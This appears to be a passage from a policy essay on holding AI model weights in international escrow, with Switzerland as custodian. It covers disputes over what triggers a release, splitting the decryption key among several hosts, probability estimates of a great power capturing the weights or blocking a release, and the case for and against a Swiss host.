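Suppose China has agreed to stop its largest training runs in return for assured access to an American model, and a copy of the weights is held in escrow in Geneva. The custodian must release it to China if the United States cuts off the service. Washington would be very unlikely to accept such terms today. In this scenario, Washington later restricts the model to "trusted partners", none of them Chinese. Beijing says this is a cut-off and demands the weights. Washington replies that the service is still running and that a release would be an illegal reexport.

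The disagreement about the trigger is realistic. Two weeks after the order of June 2026, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on one of the two Anthropic models. The government approved the model for a group of American organisations that defend critical infrastructure, while most foreign users still had no access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners.

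Both great powers could hurt Switzerland, so the likely damage might be similar whichever one it disappointed. But Switzerland only has to do nothing to satisfy Washington, and it can tell Beijing that it has not yet decided. It could not undo a mistaken release, but it could correct a mistaken delay as long as the model still had some value. The Swiss authorities would probably ask for arbitration or a panel of experts, which could take a year, and China would get an outdated model without ever being formally refused.

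In this scenario, a host's ordinary caution favours the depositor's government. Only rules agreed in advance could change that. They could, for example, list services whose interruption for 60 days counts as a cut-off, whatever the reason. The custodian could also let China use the model on the custodian's machines during the dispute, and end that access if the arbitrators ruled for Washington. This would limit the harm from a mistake, although the United States would object to it too.

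### Making the host unable to comply

Some designs prevent a host from handing over a usable model by itself. The simplest is to encrypt the weights before they reach Geneva and keep the key elsewhere. But a depositor that keeps the key can withhold it when the release is due, which leaves the beneficiary with no protection. Someone else therefore has to hold the key, and the great powers can then put pressure on that holder.

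A technique called secret sharing divides the key among several holders. Suppose the key is the number 7. The depositor chooses a straight line that has height 7 at zero and rises by 3 with each step. It gives three hosts the heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two hosts can combine their numbers to work out the slope and trace the line back to 7. A host that knows only the number 10 cannot work out the key, because lines through that point can lead back to any number. Real systems use much longer keys and a kind of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key. To require three hosts instead of two, the depositor uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

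The weights themselves don't need splitting, because anyone can store the encrypted files, even the beneficiary. The beneficiary then needs only a few short numbers to open them, so a blockade or a broken network connection could do little to stop the release. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes such a plan for an AI project run by several governments. The encrypted weights would be in parts, and decrypting them would take two thirds of the founding members. The plan is meant to prevent the United States from taking over the project's models.

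These schemes are mainly proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a related one, under which certain training runs would need approval from all or most of a set of governments, and notes that nobody has implemented a detailed design.

### The arithmetic of splitting a key

Suppose five hosts each hold one share, and any three shares open the weights. Suppose also that each host would yield to a great power with probability 0.3, independently of the others. There are ten ways to pick three hosts out of five, so the chance that exactly three yield is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 13.2 per cent. The chance that exactly four yield is 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7, or 2.8 per cent, and the chance that all five yield is 0.3⁵, or 0.2 per cent. The great power would therefore have about a 16 per cent chance of opening the weights, compared with 30 per cent if a single host held them.

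If a release needs three of the five shares, a great power can also block it by persuading three hosts to withhold theirs. If each host would agree with probability 0.3, the chance of a blocked release is again 16 per cent. Requiring more shares makes capture less likely but blocking more likely.

| Arrangement | Chance that a great power obtains the weights | Chance that it blocks a release |
|---|---|---|
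| One host | 30% | 30% |
| Any 2 of 5 shares | 47% | 3% |
| Any 3 of 5 shares | 16% | 16% |
| Any 4 of 5 shares | 3% | 47% |
| All 5 shares | 0.2% | 83% |

Harack and colleagues make a similar point about systems that license AI chips. If every key holder must agree, each of them has a veto, and an attacker who destroys one site can stop all future licences. Forethought's plan has a version of this problem, because releasing weights would need two thirds of the votes and the United States, with 52 per cent, could stop any release alone.

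The probability of 0.3 is invented, and it is unlikely to be the same for pressure to withhold a share as for pressure to surrender one. The scenario with Beijing suggests that a host will agree to withhold more readily. Suppose the chances are 50 per cent for withholding and 15 per cent for surrendering. Requiring three of the five shares would then give a 3 per cent risk of capture and a 50 per cent risk of a blocked release. Requiring two would give a risk of capture of about 16 per cent and a risk of a blocked release of about 19 per cent. An escrow meant to release something should probably require fewer shares than a scheme meant only to keep a secret.

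Splitting a key may also change how hosts behave. A government can reason that one share is useless alone, so it has less to lose by complying than a host that gives away a whole model. If this raised each host's chance of yielding from 30 to 39 per cent, the three-of-five scheme would be no safer than a single host with a 30 per cent chance of yielding. Above 50 per cent, splitting would make capture more likely than with a single host that yields equally easily. But the great power must press at least three governments, which takes more effort and is harder to keep secret.

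Theft is another weakness, because a thief can copy a share and leave the original in place. The hosts can reduce this risk by regularly replacing all the shares with new ones for the same key, which makes the old ones useless. An intelligence service would then have to steal three shares between one replacement and the next.

Splitting the weights, like encrypting them, protects them only until somebody runs the model. The state where that happens can always seize the machines by force. Harack and colleagues add that a host can control which people and equipment enter a site, and that physical access could let a state extract data even from protected chips. They suggest that each side keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines. That would keep the weights from an intruder, but also let either side end the service at any time.

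In principle, several hosts can run a model together without any of them seeing the whole model. One method splits every number in the model into shares, and another calculates on encrypted data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reported that even the best such methods at the time were about a hundred times slower than running a model normally. At that rate, a model that needs 64 accelerators would need about 6,400 to answer at the same speed, far more than a small custodian could buy.

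### Hosts that yield together

The figure of 16 per cent assumes that the five hosts decide independently. If three of them belong to the same alliance and always act together, the great power needs to win only one decision. The chance of capture and the chance of a blocked release then both return to 30 per cent, the same as with one host. If only two of the five act together, both chances are about 22 per cent.

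The founding members of Forethought's plan are the United States and eight of its allies or close partners: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Decryption takes six of the nine, so the United States would need five of the other eight. If each has a 30 per cent chance of yielding, the chance that at least five yield is about 6 per cent if they decide independently, but 30 per cent if they all decide the same way. Forethought picked the five English-speaking members because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and the other four because their place in the chip supply chain gives them bargaining power. But all eight have close ties with Washington, so they would probably yield together.

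Choosing hosts from rival blocs doesn't fully solve this. Suppose two of the five hosts are close American partners, two are close to China and one is neutral, and any three shares are enough. The United States might get each partner's share with a probability of 0.9 and could expect nothing from China's partners, so it would also need the neutral host's share. If the probability of getting that is 0.3, the chance of capture is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 24 per cent. Both powers would concentrate all their pressure on the neutral host. Two or three neutral hosts that depend on different countries would be safer.

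### The case for Switzerland and the case against it

The best argument for Switzerland is that its conduct is on record. A depositor can look up how quickly it froze Russian money, why it would not confiscate that money, and how its courts protected central bank reserves at the Bank for International Settlements from creditors. Most other candidates have no comparable history, so a depositor would have to guess how they would act. Switzerland belongs to no military alliance, and Washington and Tehran have both continued to use it as an intermediary. It can also give a custodian immunities without a new law. Harack and colleagues think a neutral state might be among the best places for facilities that check AI agreements, because neither rival would accept the other's territory.

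The main objection is that Switzerland has given way when the threat was serious. Its largest trading partners are the EU and the United States, so a Chinese depositor would have more reason to worry than an American one. Russia already denies that Switzerland is neutral. According to parliament's report on Crypto AG, Swiss law also still allows the intelligence service to work with a foreign one through a company in Switzerland.

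Defenders can reply that every alternative host is vulnerable too. The Netherlands has not been able to shield the International Criminal Court from American sanctions, and by the end of 2018 the United States had FATCA agreements with 113 jurisdictions. A state may not fully control its own data centres either. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that a centre's host country, the country where its operator is headquartered and its users' country may all claim jurisdiction over it.

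This reply is a good answer to anyone who proposes a different single host, but it does not show that Switzerland is safe enough to be the only host. Hosts are also vulnerable to different powers. Switzerland might resist China fairly easily but struggle to resist the United States, and a country that depends on Chinese trade might have the opposite problem. Several hosts with different weaknesses protect a deposit better than one host with the best reputation.

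A more basic objection is that an escrow gives its beneficiaries access to a model but no say in how the developer builds it. Hatz and colleagues would rather have medium-sized economies pool their chips, energy and researchers to train their own models, so that no foreign government could cut them off. They admit that newer methods for training one model across several countries have not yet worked at the largest scale, and that Europe will probably have far less computing power than the United States in 2030. Until such a partnership produced a competitive model, its members might still want an escrow.

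Switzerland would be more useful as one of several key holders than as the only host. How much protection it would add depends on who the other holders are and what is being demanded. Since 2022 Switzerland has adopted nearly all of the EU's sanctions, so it would add little protection against a European freeze in a group made up mostly of EU members. It would add more alongside hosts in Asia, Africa or Latin America that do not follow the EU's sanctions lists. It would add more still against a demand to hand over the weights, because Swiss law gives it better grounds to refuse a handover than a freeze.
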